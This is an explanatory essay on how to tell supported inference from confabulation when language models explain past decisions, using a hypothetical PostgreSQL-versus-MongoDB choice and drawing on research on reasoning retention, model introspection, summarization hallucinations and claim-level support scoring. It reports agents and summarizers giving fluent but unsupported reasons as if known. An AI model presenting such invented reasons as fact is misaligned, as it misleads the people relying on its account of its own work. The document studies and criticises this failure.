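# Telling inference from invention when a model explains past decisions

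## What a model can know about why a decision was made

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers increasingly let these models run commands, edit files and use other software on their own. A model working this way, called an agent, may make hundreds of choices during a project. Weeks or months later, someone may ask it to explain one of them. People also ask models to explain choices made by other agents or by human teams. The model's explanation is a reconstruction. It may draw on evidence that survives from the time of the decision, or it may be a plausible story with no evidence behind it, and the wording often doesn't show which.

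In a hypothetical case, an agent building an online shop in March chooses PostgreSQL, which stores data in linked tables, over MongoDB, which stores it in more loosely structured documents. In June a new engineer asks the agent why, and it answers, "because we needed multi-row transactions". A transaction is a group of changes that the database makes all together or not at all, which keeps the shop from taking a customer's money and then failing to save the order. Whether the engineer should believe this answer depends on the record, meaning any transcripts, tool logs, commits (saved changes to the code), notes and stored memories that survive from the time of the decision and can still be consulted.

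Suppose the project folder holds a note from March that gives transactions as the reason. The June answer is then a stated fact, at least in the sense that the record states it. If there is no note, but the code handles orders, payments and stock in transactions throughout, the same answer can be a supported inference, because the record gives good evidence for the claim without stating it. The agent must also express matching confidence, so it should add "probably". If there is neither a note nor any such code, the answer is a confabulation, a reason that a model produces because it is plausible, without support in the record, and presents as knowledge. The word implies no intent to deceive. A better reply would have been an abstention, in which the agent says that the record does not settle the question.

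### What survives from March to June

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, hold a lot of general knowledge about databases but nothing about what happened in March, unless someone has since trained the model on the project's own files. Anything not in the weights has to reach the model as text, and the text it can refer to while writing is its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a developer documentation page, lists a size of up to one million tokens (the small pieces in which models read and write text) for the company's newer models.

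Long projects outgrow the context window. Anthropic mainly recommends compaction, which replaces an agent's long history with a shorter summary from which the agent continues. The agent can no longer see any reason that the summary leaves out, although the full log may still be stored somewhere. Anthropic also offers a function that clears old tool calls and their results as the window fills up, and a memory tool that lets an agent keep notes across sessions. Whether the June agent finds a note therefore depends on what somebody, or the agent itself, saved in March.

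The most direct evidence of how a model arrived at a choice would be its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Many systems drop this text between turns, and the rules differ by company and by model. Anthropic says its programming interface keeps earlier reasoning by default from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards, and strips it for older models in those two lines. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 sees the reasoning from earlier turns by default, but the models before it do not. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, developers must send the reasoning back in later turns if the model called a tool. If it didn't, the system ignores any reasoning they send back.

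More of the reasoning becomes unavailable over three months. A team may well have moved to a newer model by June, and OpenAI allows a model to reuse reasoning only from its own model family. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* lists which models can read each other's reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read that of Claude Fable 5.1, and reasoning from several recent models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. In such cases the request still succeeds, and the model answers without the missing text. The response lists what the system dropped, but someone has to check that list. OpenAI also keeps stored responses for only 30 days unless the developer has attached them to a conversation, so unattached responses from March are gone by June. A human investigator cannot use the reasoning that OpenAI does preserve, because the company hides its text even from the developer.

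Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, measured what these deletions cost. They ran eight models through tasks of two to eight turns with real tools, once with the full history and once with all reasoning from earlier turns removed. The actions and their results stayed in place, so the models were in much the same position as the June agent: they could see what they had done but not the thinking that had led to it. The effect on the success rate ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3, depending on the model. Size did not explain the difference. The experiment scored completed tasks and not explanations, but it does establish that some models depend heavily on their earlier reasoning and that others hardly use it. (The same paper lists Anthropic as a provider that strips old turns. Anthropic's own documentation now limits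 this to its older models.)

*CORE* (2025), a proposal for giving models a lasting store of meaning, starts from the observation that the internal representations behind each output vanish once the model has produced it, so the model has to rebuild them from the visible transcript at every new turn. But if exactly the same text is still in the context window, the same model will compute the same internal values again and can draw on them in whatever it writes next. The values will differ if the reasoning has disappeared, a summary has replaced the conversation, or a different model is answering.

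### Why a fluent answer comes anyway

The agent can still answer despite these losses. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes how, when a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the model runs again and generates the explanation one token at a time. If facts about the earlier run, such as the activations (internal values) that produced the output, are not available to the new run, the explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt does not help, because the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing non-existent court cases from ChatGPT. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it told them that they were.

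The fluency comes from training. Models learn from a lot of human writing, in which people often explain why they did things, and transactions are a common argument for PostgreSQL. A "why" question also presupposes that there was a reason, and sometimes presupposes other facts. "Why did we leave MongoDB after the outage?" is a false-premise question if the record contains no outage or shows that the shop never ran on MongoDB. A model that gives the most natural reply will still supply a reason.

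In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested models on choosing compiler settings, which affect how fast a program runs, and on tuning the settings with which another model learns. When the available signals contained little information about the real causes, the models' actions tended to work while their explanations were wrong, a gap of 31 percentage points. When the signals were informative, the gap reversed, at 30 points, with correct diagnoses and poor fixes. The explanations were equally coherent in both cases. Chacón Sartori describes this result using the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Training on text that people find compelling rewards the lovely kind. The combined swing of 61 points has a wide confidence interval, from 33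 to 91, and the experiment covered only two kinds of task, but it still gives reason not to treat coherence as a sign of knowledge.

Wang (2026) gives a related warning about models that explain people's decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* distinguishes predicting a choice, writing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. An explanation requires evidence that the account tracks what shaped the choice. Wang argues that a study should compare the supposed explanation with weaker rivals, such as a narrator that learns the outcome and then writes reasons to fit. The same comparison works for the shop. We could tell a second model only that an online shop runs on PostgreSQL and ask it why. If it also writes "multi-row transactions", nothing in the first agent's answer shows that it came from March. The answer may still be correct, and a note may support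 it, but its fluency is not evidence for it.

### Record support and causal faithfulness

So far the question has been about record support, the degree to which the record makes a claim more credible than it would be without the record. An explanation has causal faithfulness if the stated reason did influence the decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. The terms are easy to confuse because researchers who study automatic summaries use "faithfulness" for record support, while researchers who study model explanations use it for the causal property.

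| | Transactions did cause the choice | Transactions did not cause the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **The record supports "transactions"** | A March note gives transactions as the reason, and without that need the agent would have taken MongoDB. | A March note gives transactions as the reason, but the agent took PostgreSQL because a template it had copied already contained it, and wrote the note afterwards. |
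| **The record does not support "transactions"** | There is no note and no telling code. The June answer is a guess that happens to be true. | There is no note and no telling code. The agent chose on hosting price, and the June answer is a guess that happens to be false. |

Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, calls the human counterpart of the lucky guess at the bottom left "veridical confabulation" and gives the example of a patient who has lost access to the facts of his own life but, when asked his age, happens to guess the right number. A reader who checks the June answer against the truth will accept it, but one who checks it against the record will not. The second reader has better reason for caution, because the same habit of answering will produce a falsehood next time.

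The top right cell is more troublesome in practice because the engineer who finds the note has done everything right. The note is also a reconstruction, though a much earlier one, and Sarkar's argument applies to it too. Reading the record cannot show that the template was the real cause if nothing in the record mentions it. Someone has to intervene to show that, for instance by running the March decision again without the template, or by working with experiments in which the researchers planted the cause.

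Checking whether the record supports an explanation requires less, but it is still laborious. A longer June answer might be, "We needed transactions, the team already knew PostgreSQL, and hosting was cheaper." This contains three atomic claims, meaning single statements that can be checked separately, and the record may support one but not the others. The strictest relation between a record and a claim is entailment, which holds when a reader who accepts the record would also accept the claim. The March note entails that transactions were the stated reason. The code is evidence for this but does not entail it. There are usually too many claims for people to check, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, although the judge can also be wrong.

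### Support as a likelihood ratio

The degrees of record support become clearer with some arithmetic. Let R be the claim that the agent chose PostgreSQL for the sake of transactions, and E the evidence in the record. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then gives:

odds of R after seeing E = odds of R before × (probability of E if R is true ÷ probability of E if R is false)

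The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. All the numbers that follow are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Someone who knows only that the project is an online shop might give R odds of 1 to 1. Suppose two thirds of projects that choose a database for its transactions end up with code like the shop's, compared with one third of projects that choose for other reasons. Such code is twice as likely if R is true, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A record that is equally likely whether or not R is true leaves the probability at 0.5. An explicit note from March might be fifty times as likely if R is true, which would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.98.

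In this account, a reason's plausibility is its prior probability, and inference means updating that probability on evidence. A very plausible reason may start at odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, and an empty record leaves it there. An agent that states it as fact will be right nine times out of ten but will have inferred nothing. A strange reason, such as the copied template, may start at odds of 1 to 9. If the first commit contains the template's own files, and that is eighteen times as likely if the template decided the matter as if it didn't, the odds rise to 2 to 1, a probability of about 0.67. The template is still less probable than the very plausible reason, but it has far more evidence behind it.

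The ratio depends heavily on its denominator, which reflects what else could have produced the evidence. A team may write code full of transactions because it already has PostgreSQL, so such code may be weak evidence of why the team chose it. If nearly every project on PostgreSQL ends up with such code, the ratio falls back towards 1. A missing note can also be evidence. Suppose the team writes a note four times out of five when transactions decide its choice of database. The probability of finding no note is then 0.2 if R is true and close to 1 if R is false, so its absence lowers the probability of R from 0.5 to about 0.17.

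Chacón Sartori defines the "observability gap" for the record as a whole as 1 − I(O;C)/H(C), where H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes before anyone looks and I(O;C) is the average amount by which the observable signals reduce it. A gap of 0 means that the signals fully identify the causes, and a gap of 1 means that they give no information about them. The shop example starts at even odds, which is one bit of uncertainty. Checking for a signal that appears in two thirds of the true cases and one third of the false ones removes about 0.08 bits on average, which leaves a gap of 0.92. Finding the signal raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.67. That is evidence, but most of the uncertainty remains, and an agent that drops the "probably" at that point is overstating its case.

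### Confabulation in people

The idea of confabulation comes from medicine. Korsakoff described it in patients with amnesia, as *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts, and in 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous, dream-like stories from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a patient called Henry, who has been married for 30 years but says it has been four months. When asked how he could then have four children, he says they are adopted, which they are not. He is sincere both times, and he fills the gap with something that would make sense given what he still knows.

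Such answers are hard to catch because they are usually ordinary. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told the radiologist while waiting for a brain scan that he had come to hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing because he or she had no independent knowledge of MG's day.

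Healthy people do something similar. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed many psychological experiments and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for reasons, they turn to general theories about what would plausibly cause such a response, so their reports are right only when the true cause happens to be a plausible one. The paper also observes that people easily give reasons for liking a certain person but are stumped when asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name.

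One experiment in their review, by Bem and McConnell, is close to the June question. The researchers measured students' opinions and a week later led some of them to write an essay against their own view, while letting them feel free to refuse. These students' opinions moved towards the essay. When asked what they had thought the week before, they reported their new opinion as the old one, while a control group remembered correctly. The researchers could detect the mistake only because they had the earlier questionnaire. Later work on choice blindness also relies on such a record. In these experiments, researchers secretly swap what a person has chosen, and the person justifies the swapped item. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the researchers could show the error because they had recorded the original choice independently of the report. The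 same paper cites a 2021 experiment in which people's reports reflected both internal evidence from the decision and outside feedback, so human explanations need not be wholly invented.

Psychological research on source monitoring studies how people judge where a memory came from. Bernecker illustrates the typical failure, misattribution, with someone who remembers hearing trivia from a friend but in fact read it in a newspaper. An agent makes a similar mistake when it presents a general argument about databases, absorbed in training, as a memory of the project.

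Researchers do not agree on what defines confabulation in people. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* uses a common clinical definition, the generation of false memories without intention to deceive. Bernecker rejects falsity as the test because a confabulation can be true by luck, and rejects poor evidence because a confabulation can be well justified and a genuine memory badly justified. Bernecker instead defines confabulation by the lack of a causal link to the original experience. That may well be right for human memory, but for models, a definition based on the record has the practical advantage that an outsider can apply it.

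### How far the comparison with models holds

Sarkar thinks that even "post-hoc rationalisation" is too generous a term for what models do, since it suggests that they look inward, and proposes "exoplanation" for text that only has the form of an explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also notes that current models' accounts of their decisions are often plausible but may bear no relation to the original computation, and examines whether training could fix this.

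Some evidence, however, suggests that models can draw on their earlier internal states when explaining a decision. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that conversation alone cannot separate introspection from confabulation, and so intervenes directly in the computation. In one experiment, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the reply. When asked afterwards whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the internal pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the best models more often accepted the word as intended. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect, so the answer must have drawn on earlier internal states. The models therefore had some access to whether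 they had meant the word, but they made up an explanation of why it had been on their mind. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an added concept only about 20% of the time, even under the best settings.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute the stronger readings of such results. They repeated the test of noticing an added concept on four models with public weights, as they did not have access to the Claude models. They included trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept, with no internal interference. The models often reported interference in these trials too, which suggests that they were detecting anything unusual rather than interference in particular. Comparisons between models also give mixed results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)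 contrasts two studies. In the first, by Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behaviour could. In the second, by Song and colleagues, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a similar objection, that a model's apparent advantage in describing itself is largely explained by its similarity to other models.

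The June question doesn't depend on much of this dispute. Lindsey's models still had the sentence and the forced word in their context. An agent that has lost the March conversation, or that runs on a newer model, has no earlier state to examine, however good its introspection may be. It can only read the project files, as the new engineer could.

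## What human readers count as inference and as invention in summaries

The engineer and the June agent both have to work out what a set of old files supports. Researchers who study automatic summaries face a simpler version of this problem because they have the whole source. They typically ask human readers to compare a summary with its source and mark each span (a word or run of words) that the source does not support. How often the readers agree shows how clear the line between inference and invention is.

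### Added content in news summaries

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) paired each of 500 BBC articles with the journalist's own one-sentence introduction and with one-sentence summaries from four neural systems, making 2,500 pairs. Three annotators read each pair and sorted the unsupported spans into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the article. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article and that a reader could not infer from it. Paraphrases and inferences from the article did not count as hallucinations.

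One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as a likely rival. One model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because it wrongly combines a name and an office that both appear in the article. Another model wrote that the election was in 2016. The year is extrinsic because the article doesn't mention it, but it is correct.

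Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination that all three annotators had marked, and most of these were extrinsic. The annotators then checked the hallucinated summaries using Wikipedia and Google, and over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong. Even in the best system, only about one in ten was true. The journalists' sentences also contained hallucinations in 76.9% of cases, because journalists add what they know about a story. Maynez and colleagues presumed these additions were true. They argue a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is factual. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization (2021)* later gave true and false additions separate labels.

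To measure agreement, Maynez and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators agreed less on whether a word was faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic (kappa of 0.67 to 0.73) than on whether a summary was true (0.88 to 0.91), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Truth was probably easier to judge because they could look it up. If a team left no record of why it chose its database, nobody can look up the reason, so anyone judging an account of it has to rely on the first, harder question.

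Faithfulness is even harder to judge when a summary heavily rewords its source. *FEQA* (2020) reports that people agree less about the faithfulness of summaries that rephrase their source than of those that nearly copy it. An account of why decisions were made seldom copies its source, because it has to combine notes, code and messages that nobody wrote as an explanation.

### Circumstantial inference in conversations

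People in a conversation leave out what they both already know, whereas news articles spell most things out. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) studied how models fill these gaps. They used dialogues from SAMSum, a set of short messenger-style chats that linguists wrote for research, and DialogSum, which contains spoken conversations from everyday life. GPT-4 and the much smaller Alpaca-13B summarized the dialogues from an instruction without examples. For comparison, the researchers used existing annotations of older models' summaries of the same dialogues. These older models were trained specifically to summarize, and most were variants of a model called BART.

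The researchers hired two linguists as fact-checkers and asked them to mark the shortest spans that misrepresented the dialogue or added information without evidence, but not common knowledge or logical inferences. The two linguists' spans matched with an F1 score of 66.94%, which combines the share of each linguist's marks that the other also made. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the errors into types.

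One type was new. In a circumstantial inference, the model adds a detail for which the conversation gives circumstantial but no direct evidence. The idea draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers give enough information but not too much. In one example, Peyton has been asking Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron answers "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton a daughter, which neither of them says. (The similar-sounding "circumstantial error" of Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Believe Everything You Read*, is a wrong date, time or place.)

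About 38% of the errors in the summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% for BART. Logical errors, such as events in the wrong order, fell from over half of all errors to 17%. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, with inconsistencies in about 23% of its summaries, but many of the newer models' errors were plausible and easy to miss. The exact shares may be imprecise because one person assigned the error types, and there is no agreement figure for them.

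Automatic detectors also struggled with the newer models' summaries. Four established tools scored between 40% and 50% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Asking ChatGPT about each type of error separately worked best, reaching 70%, compared with 76% on the older models' summaries. The separate question about circumstantial inference noticeably improved detection of that type. However, the spans this method marked matched the linguists' spans poorly, with an F1 of 33%.

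### One dialogue, claim by claim

The paper's main example is a chat between Greg and Betsy. Greg calls Betsy "honey" and tells her he has to stay late at work. She answers "Again?" and asks about Johnny. Greg asks whether she could pick Johnny up, and she twice asks what happens if she can't. She then explains that she has to work long hours too, and that Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary of the chat contains at least six claims.

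| Claim in the summary | Evidence in the chat | What a careful reader could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Greg has to stay after work. | He says so. | The claim as it stands |
| Someone has to fetch Johnny from kindergarten. | Greg asks Betsy to "pick him up", and she mentions the kindergarten. | The claim as it stands, since hardly any other reading makes sense |
| Tuesdays are usually Greg's turn. | Betsy says so. | The claim, at least as Betsy's view |
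| Johnny is their son. | "Honey", and the shared kindergarten duty | "Probably their son" |
| There is a conflict. | "Again?", and the question that Betsy repeats | The claim, if "conflict" means a disagreement about the pick-up |
| Betsy can't go because she is working long hours. | She gives this reason. | "Betsy says she can't go because..." |

Ferracane and colleagues single out "their son" as the claim without direct evidence. "Honey" supports it only weakly. In the Cameron example, the researchers take the word as a sign that a parent is speaking to a child, but here one adult says it to another, and the two seem to be a couple. The kindergarten duty is better evidence, because adults who share such a duty are usually raising the child together. Still, Johnny could be a stepson or a grandson. "A child they both look after" would avoid the problem without omitting anything the reader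 needs.

Betsy's refusal is the closest the chat comes to a decision with a reason. The chat entails that she gave her working hours as the reason, but not that they were the actual reason. She asked "What if I can't?" twice before she mentioned work, and she may simply have been tired of covering for Greg. A summary that attributed her refusal to resentment would have some circumstantial evidence in the word "Again?", but far less than "their son" has. A careful reader would treat that explanation as a guess.

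### Categories between supported and invented

Readers who may only answer yes or no have to call "their son" either faithful or a hallucination. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds two labels between "consistent" and "unwanted". A "benign" span is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it well enough for a reader to accept it. A span is "questionable" if people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination. Eleven annotators, most of them experts on the subject, labelled 660 summaries by ten models.

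The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. It was 0.748 for the two clear labels, consistent and unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when they grouped benign summaries with consistent ones, and to 0.58 when they added questionable as a third class. The paper reports only that agreement on benign and questionable was low, without separate figures for either. These numbers come from a second round, in which the annotators discussed their differences. When they worked alone, agreement could be as low as 0.

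Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) consider such labels too vague and define their own in logical terms in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. Let D be the source document, E external knowledge about the world, and s a sentence of the summary.

- s is supported if D entails it. The support is explicit if D contains an equivalent statement, and implicit otherwise.
- s is Out-Dependent if D does not entail it but D and E together do.
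- s is Fabricated if D does not contradict it, and even D and E together do not entail it.
- s is Contradicting if D entails that it is false.
- s is Ambiguous if different readings of it, or of D, lead to different labels.

In one article, the golfer Jack Nicklaus wears a green jacket, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. The sentence is Out-Dependent because only a reader who knows what the jacket stands for can confirm it. Of 2,044 sentences, 61% had explicit support, 13% had implicit support, about 15% were Fabricated or Contradicting, 9% were Out-Dependent, and under 1% were Ambiguous. A second annotator reviewed each label, but the paper reports no agreement figure, so it isn't clear that the stricter definitions made readers agree more.

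Ding and colleagues revisited some of the FaithBench labels. One summary described a factory's explosion in July 2013 as the "last" one there, which two of three FaithBench annotators had labeled questionable. Ding and colleagues label it Out-Dependent because a search outside the article can show whether it is true.

Some disagreements come from ambiguous wording rather than missing knowledge. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) adds ambiguity labels to a set of meeting summaries and distinguishes 16 types of ambiguity. One of its examples, from a news summary, refers to "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both, or that he commented on climate change and Brexit is a separate item. Only the second reading fits the article. Two good annotators will disagree if one notices only the first reading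 and the other notices only the second. Explanations of decisions are prone to this because many connecting words are vague about cause. "The team moved to PostgreSQL after the outage" could mean that the outage was the reason for the move, or only that it happened first.

### Error rates in recent models

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting invented reasons. Annotators checked Llama-3.3-70B's summaries of 192 chats between a person and an AI assistant for ten types of error. One type, "extrinsic context", covers explanations that the summarizer adds from outside the conversation, including why a speaker said something. It also covers definitions and corrections, so its frequency is not a rate of invented motives. These additions tended to come at the end of a summary, where the model often added a closing comment. Another type, "viewpoint distortion",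 applies when a summary presents something a speaker said as plain fact, as GPT-4 did with Betsy's reason. It occurred in 20.8% of the Llama summaries.

| Study | Sources | Model | Error rate according to human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferracane and colleagues | Everyday dialogues | GPT-4 | About 23% of summaries |
| Bao and colleagues | Short passages that detectors found hard | GPT-4o | 39% of summaries, or 66% with questionable and benign spans |
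| Ding and colleagues | Passages from the FaithBench collection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% of sentences |
| Ding and colleagues | The same | GPT-5 | About 6% of sentences |
| Ding and colleagues | The same | Qwen3-8B | 32% of sentences |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Chats with an AI assistant | Llama-3.3-70B | 70.3% of summaries |

The studies count different things, so the table does not rank the models. The summaries in Ding and colleagues' collection have about five sentences each. If errors were independent, a rate of 6% per sentence would put an error in about 27% of such summaries (1 − 0.94⁵), which is close to GPT-4's rate on dialogues. Independence is a reasonable assumption here, because the researchers found that an error in one sentence did little to predict an error in the next. Llama's figure is high partly because the list of errors was broad, including turns in the wrong order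 and small changes of meaning.

These rates describe models from 2023 to 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several more. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examines summaries of clinical trials written by a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models regularly made unsupported claims, which were the main failing. Only one annotator scored the 51 pairs of outputs, so the result doesn't show whether a second reader would have agreed.

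### Why agreement figures vary so much

Annotators agree far more when researchers have planted the errors. *LongNovel* (2026) tests summaries of novels and novel chapters of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some errors in the summaries occurred naturally, and researchers created others by having models insert chosen types of mistakes, including false causes, into sound summaries. Two annotators compared each faulty summary with a sound one and the source, and their agreement on whether a summary contained a hallucination was 0.902. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) also showed annotators an original text next to an edited one, and reports kappas from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English.

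Readers can agree very poorly on errors when they have no clean version for comparison. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups marked error spans in the same texts. Their F1 was 0.28 to 0.34 when any overlap counted as a match, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the error type also had to match. Part of the gap comes from the task, because exact spans are harder to agree on than a label for a whole summary. But like these two groups, an engineer who reads the June answer has no correct version to compare it with.

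Agreement on a whole text can also hide errors in its parts. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections in which people had given each summary a single label. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models rate every sentence, then tested whether the human labels followed each summary's lowest rating, as the rule requires, or its average. The labels correlated better with the average for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. An annotator then checked sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed 50% to 89% of them as unfaithful. The samples were small, with 10 to 28 sentences per collection. Readers could easily accept the longer June answer in the same way if the record supports only two of its three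 reasons, so they should judge each reason separately.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports further signs of missed errors. Two of its authors re-examined 141 summaries for which the labels from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original human label did not all match. Where both models' labels differed from the human label, the two authors agreed with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. But they had read the models' reasons before deciding. Those reasons may have revealed errors that the original annotators had overlooked, or their fluency may have persuaded the two authors. The design cannot separate these possibilities, and the second is a particular worry in research on plausible explanations.

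### From summaries to reasons

Four labeling schemes would classify the June answer about transactions differently when only the shop's code supports it. Under Ferracane and colleagues' scheme, it is a circumstantial inference. A FaithBench annotator might call it benign or questionable. Under Ding and colleagues' scheme, it is Fabricated, because the code and general knowledge about databases do not entail it. Ramnath and colleagues would class it as extrinsic context.

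Cases like this should be more common in accounts of reasons than in news summaries, because people and agents often record what they did without recording why. Outside knowledge also helps less, since a search can confirm what a green jacket means in golf but not why one team chose PostgreSQL. Much of what summarization researchers could settle as Out-Dependent would remain a matter of judgement in accounts of reasons.

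Low agreement between readers limits how well any automatic metric can score against human labels. If two readers each label half of a set of reasons as invented, chance alone would make them agree on half of the set, so a kappa of 0.58 means that they agree on 79% of it ((0.79 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.58). A metric that copied one reader perfectly would score only 79% against the other. Labels from more readers give a more reliable standard if the disagreements are mistakes, but a majority vote hides disagreements that arise because careful people weigh the same evidence differently.

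Researchers also disagree about whether a summary should contain inferences. Koupaee and colleagues count a summary as faithful only if the source entails it. Ramnath and colleagues are even stricter about motives. In one of their examples, it is an error to say that a person asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". A strict rule is easier to apply, and it protects readers who cannot see which parts the model added. The early evidence also supports it, since nine out of ten additions in the BBC study were false.

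On the other side, Maynez and colleagues point out that people naturally use background knowledge when they summarize, and Ferracane and colleagues think that circumstantial inferences may be reasonable in everyday conversation. A summary of Greg and Betsy's chat that left their relationship entirely open would be accurate but rather odd. For Ferracane and colleagues, the answer depends on the stakes. Inferring from a talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes is more serious than inferring that two people are related. The choice of rule also changes how models rank. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes fourth of ten models if only unwanted hallucinations count, but ties for seventh if questionable and benign ones count too.

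Neither view carries over unchanged to accounts of reasons. The permissive view accepts additions that are true, but nobody can check whether a reason is true when the record doesn't include it. The strict view rejects inferences from the shop's code along with pure guesses, even if the agent writes "probably". Annotators could instead ask how strongly the record supports each reason and whether the wording matches that strength. Ding and colleagues already apply a version of the second question to anonymous claims in a source, which a summary may repeat only if it conveys the uncertainty. By this standard, "probably their son" passes but "probably because they were hungry" fails, because people look up recipes for many reasons and the chat gives no sign of which one applied.

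## Automatic measures of whether a source supports a claim

Researchers have also built programs that compare a text with its source. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the web page for a public test of such programs called LLM-AggreFact, defines the task as checking whether a passage logically supports a statement. When the passage comes from a project's files, the task is a yes-or-no version of record support.

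### How a support score works

The usual method has five steps.

1. A language model splits the account into atomic claims.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with "the agent".
3. A search program retrieves the passages of the record that best match the claim.
4. A checker, usually another model, decides whether these passages entail the claim.
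5. The program combines the verdicts into one score:

support score = supported claims ÷ all claims

*MedScore* (2025) credits FActScore, a method from 2023, with making this combination of splitting and checking popular.

Suppose the engineer asks why the shop runs on PostgreSQL, and the agent answers, "In March I compared PostgreSQL with MongoDB. I chose PostgreSQL and created tables for orders and payments. I chose it because we needed multi-row transactions." In this version, there is no note about the choice, and the code contains no transactions.

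| Claim | What the record holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent worked on the database in March. | Commits with March dates | Supported |
| It compared PostgreSQL with MongoDB. | A log in which it opens the manuals of both | Supported |
| It chose PostgreSQL. | The shop's settings file | Supported |
| It created tables for orders and payments. | The first commit | Supported |
| It chose PostgreSQL because the shop needed multi-row transactions. | Nothing | Unsupported |

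The score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, but the one unsupported claim is the only one that gives the reason the engineer asked for. The agent could raise its score to 0.9 by adding five more correct details from the commits. *MedScore* warns that repeated claims can also artificially raise or lower scores.

The score also doesn't measure what the agent leaves out. If the agent had listed the four facts and given no reason, it would have scored 1.0. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore also measured recall in *VeriFact*, meaning the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. They found that the models with the most accurate claims did not always have the best recall. But measuring recall requires a reference list of facts, and a lost reason can't be included in that list.

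### How checkers reach a verdict

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second. FactCC (2020) was trained on sentences altered by rule, for instance by swapping names or numbers, so its training data contained few false reasons. SummaC (2022) pairs each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the source, and its simplest version keeps only the best match. That version can therefore miss a reason that follows only from two source sentences together. AlignScore (2023) compares each summary sentence with a longer stretch of the source, but still checks the summary one sentence at a time. According to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), MiniCheck (2024) showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at this task. MiniCheck also checks each claim separately, without considering how it relates to the others.

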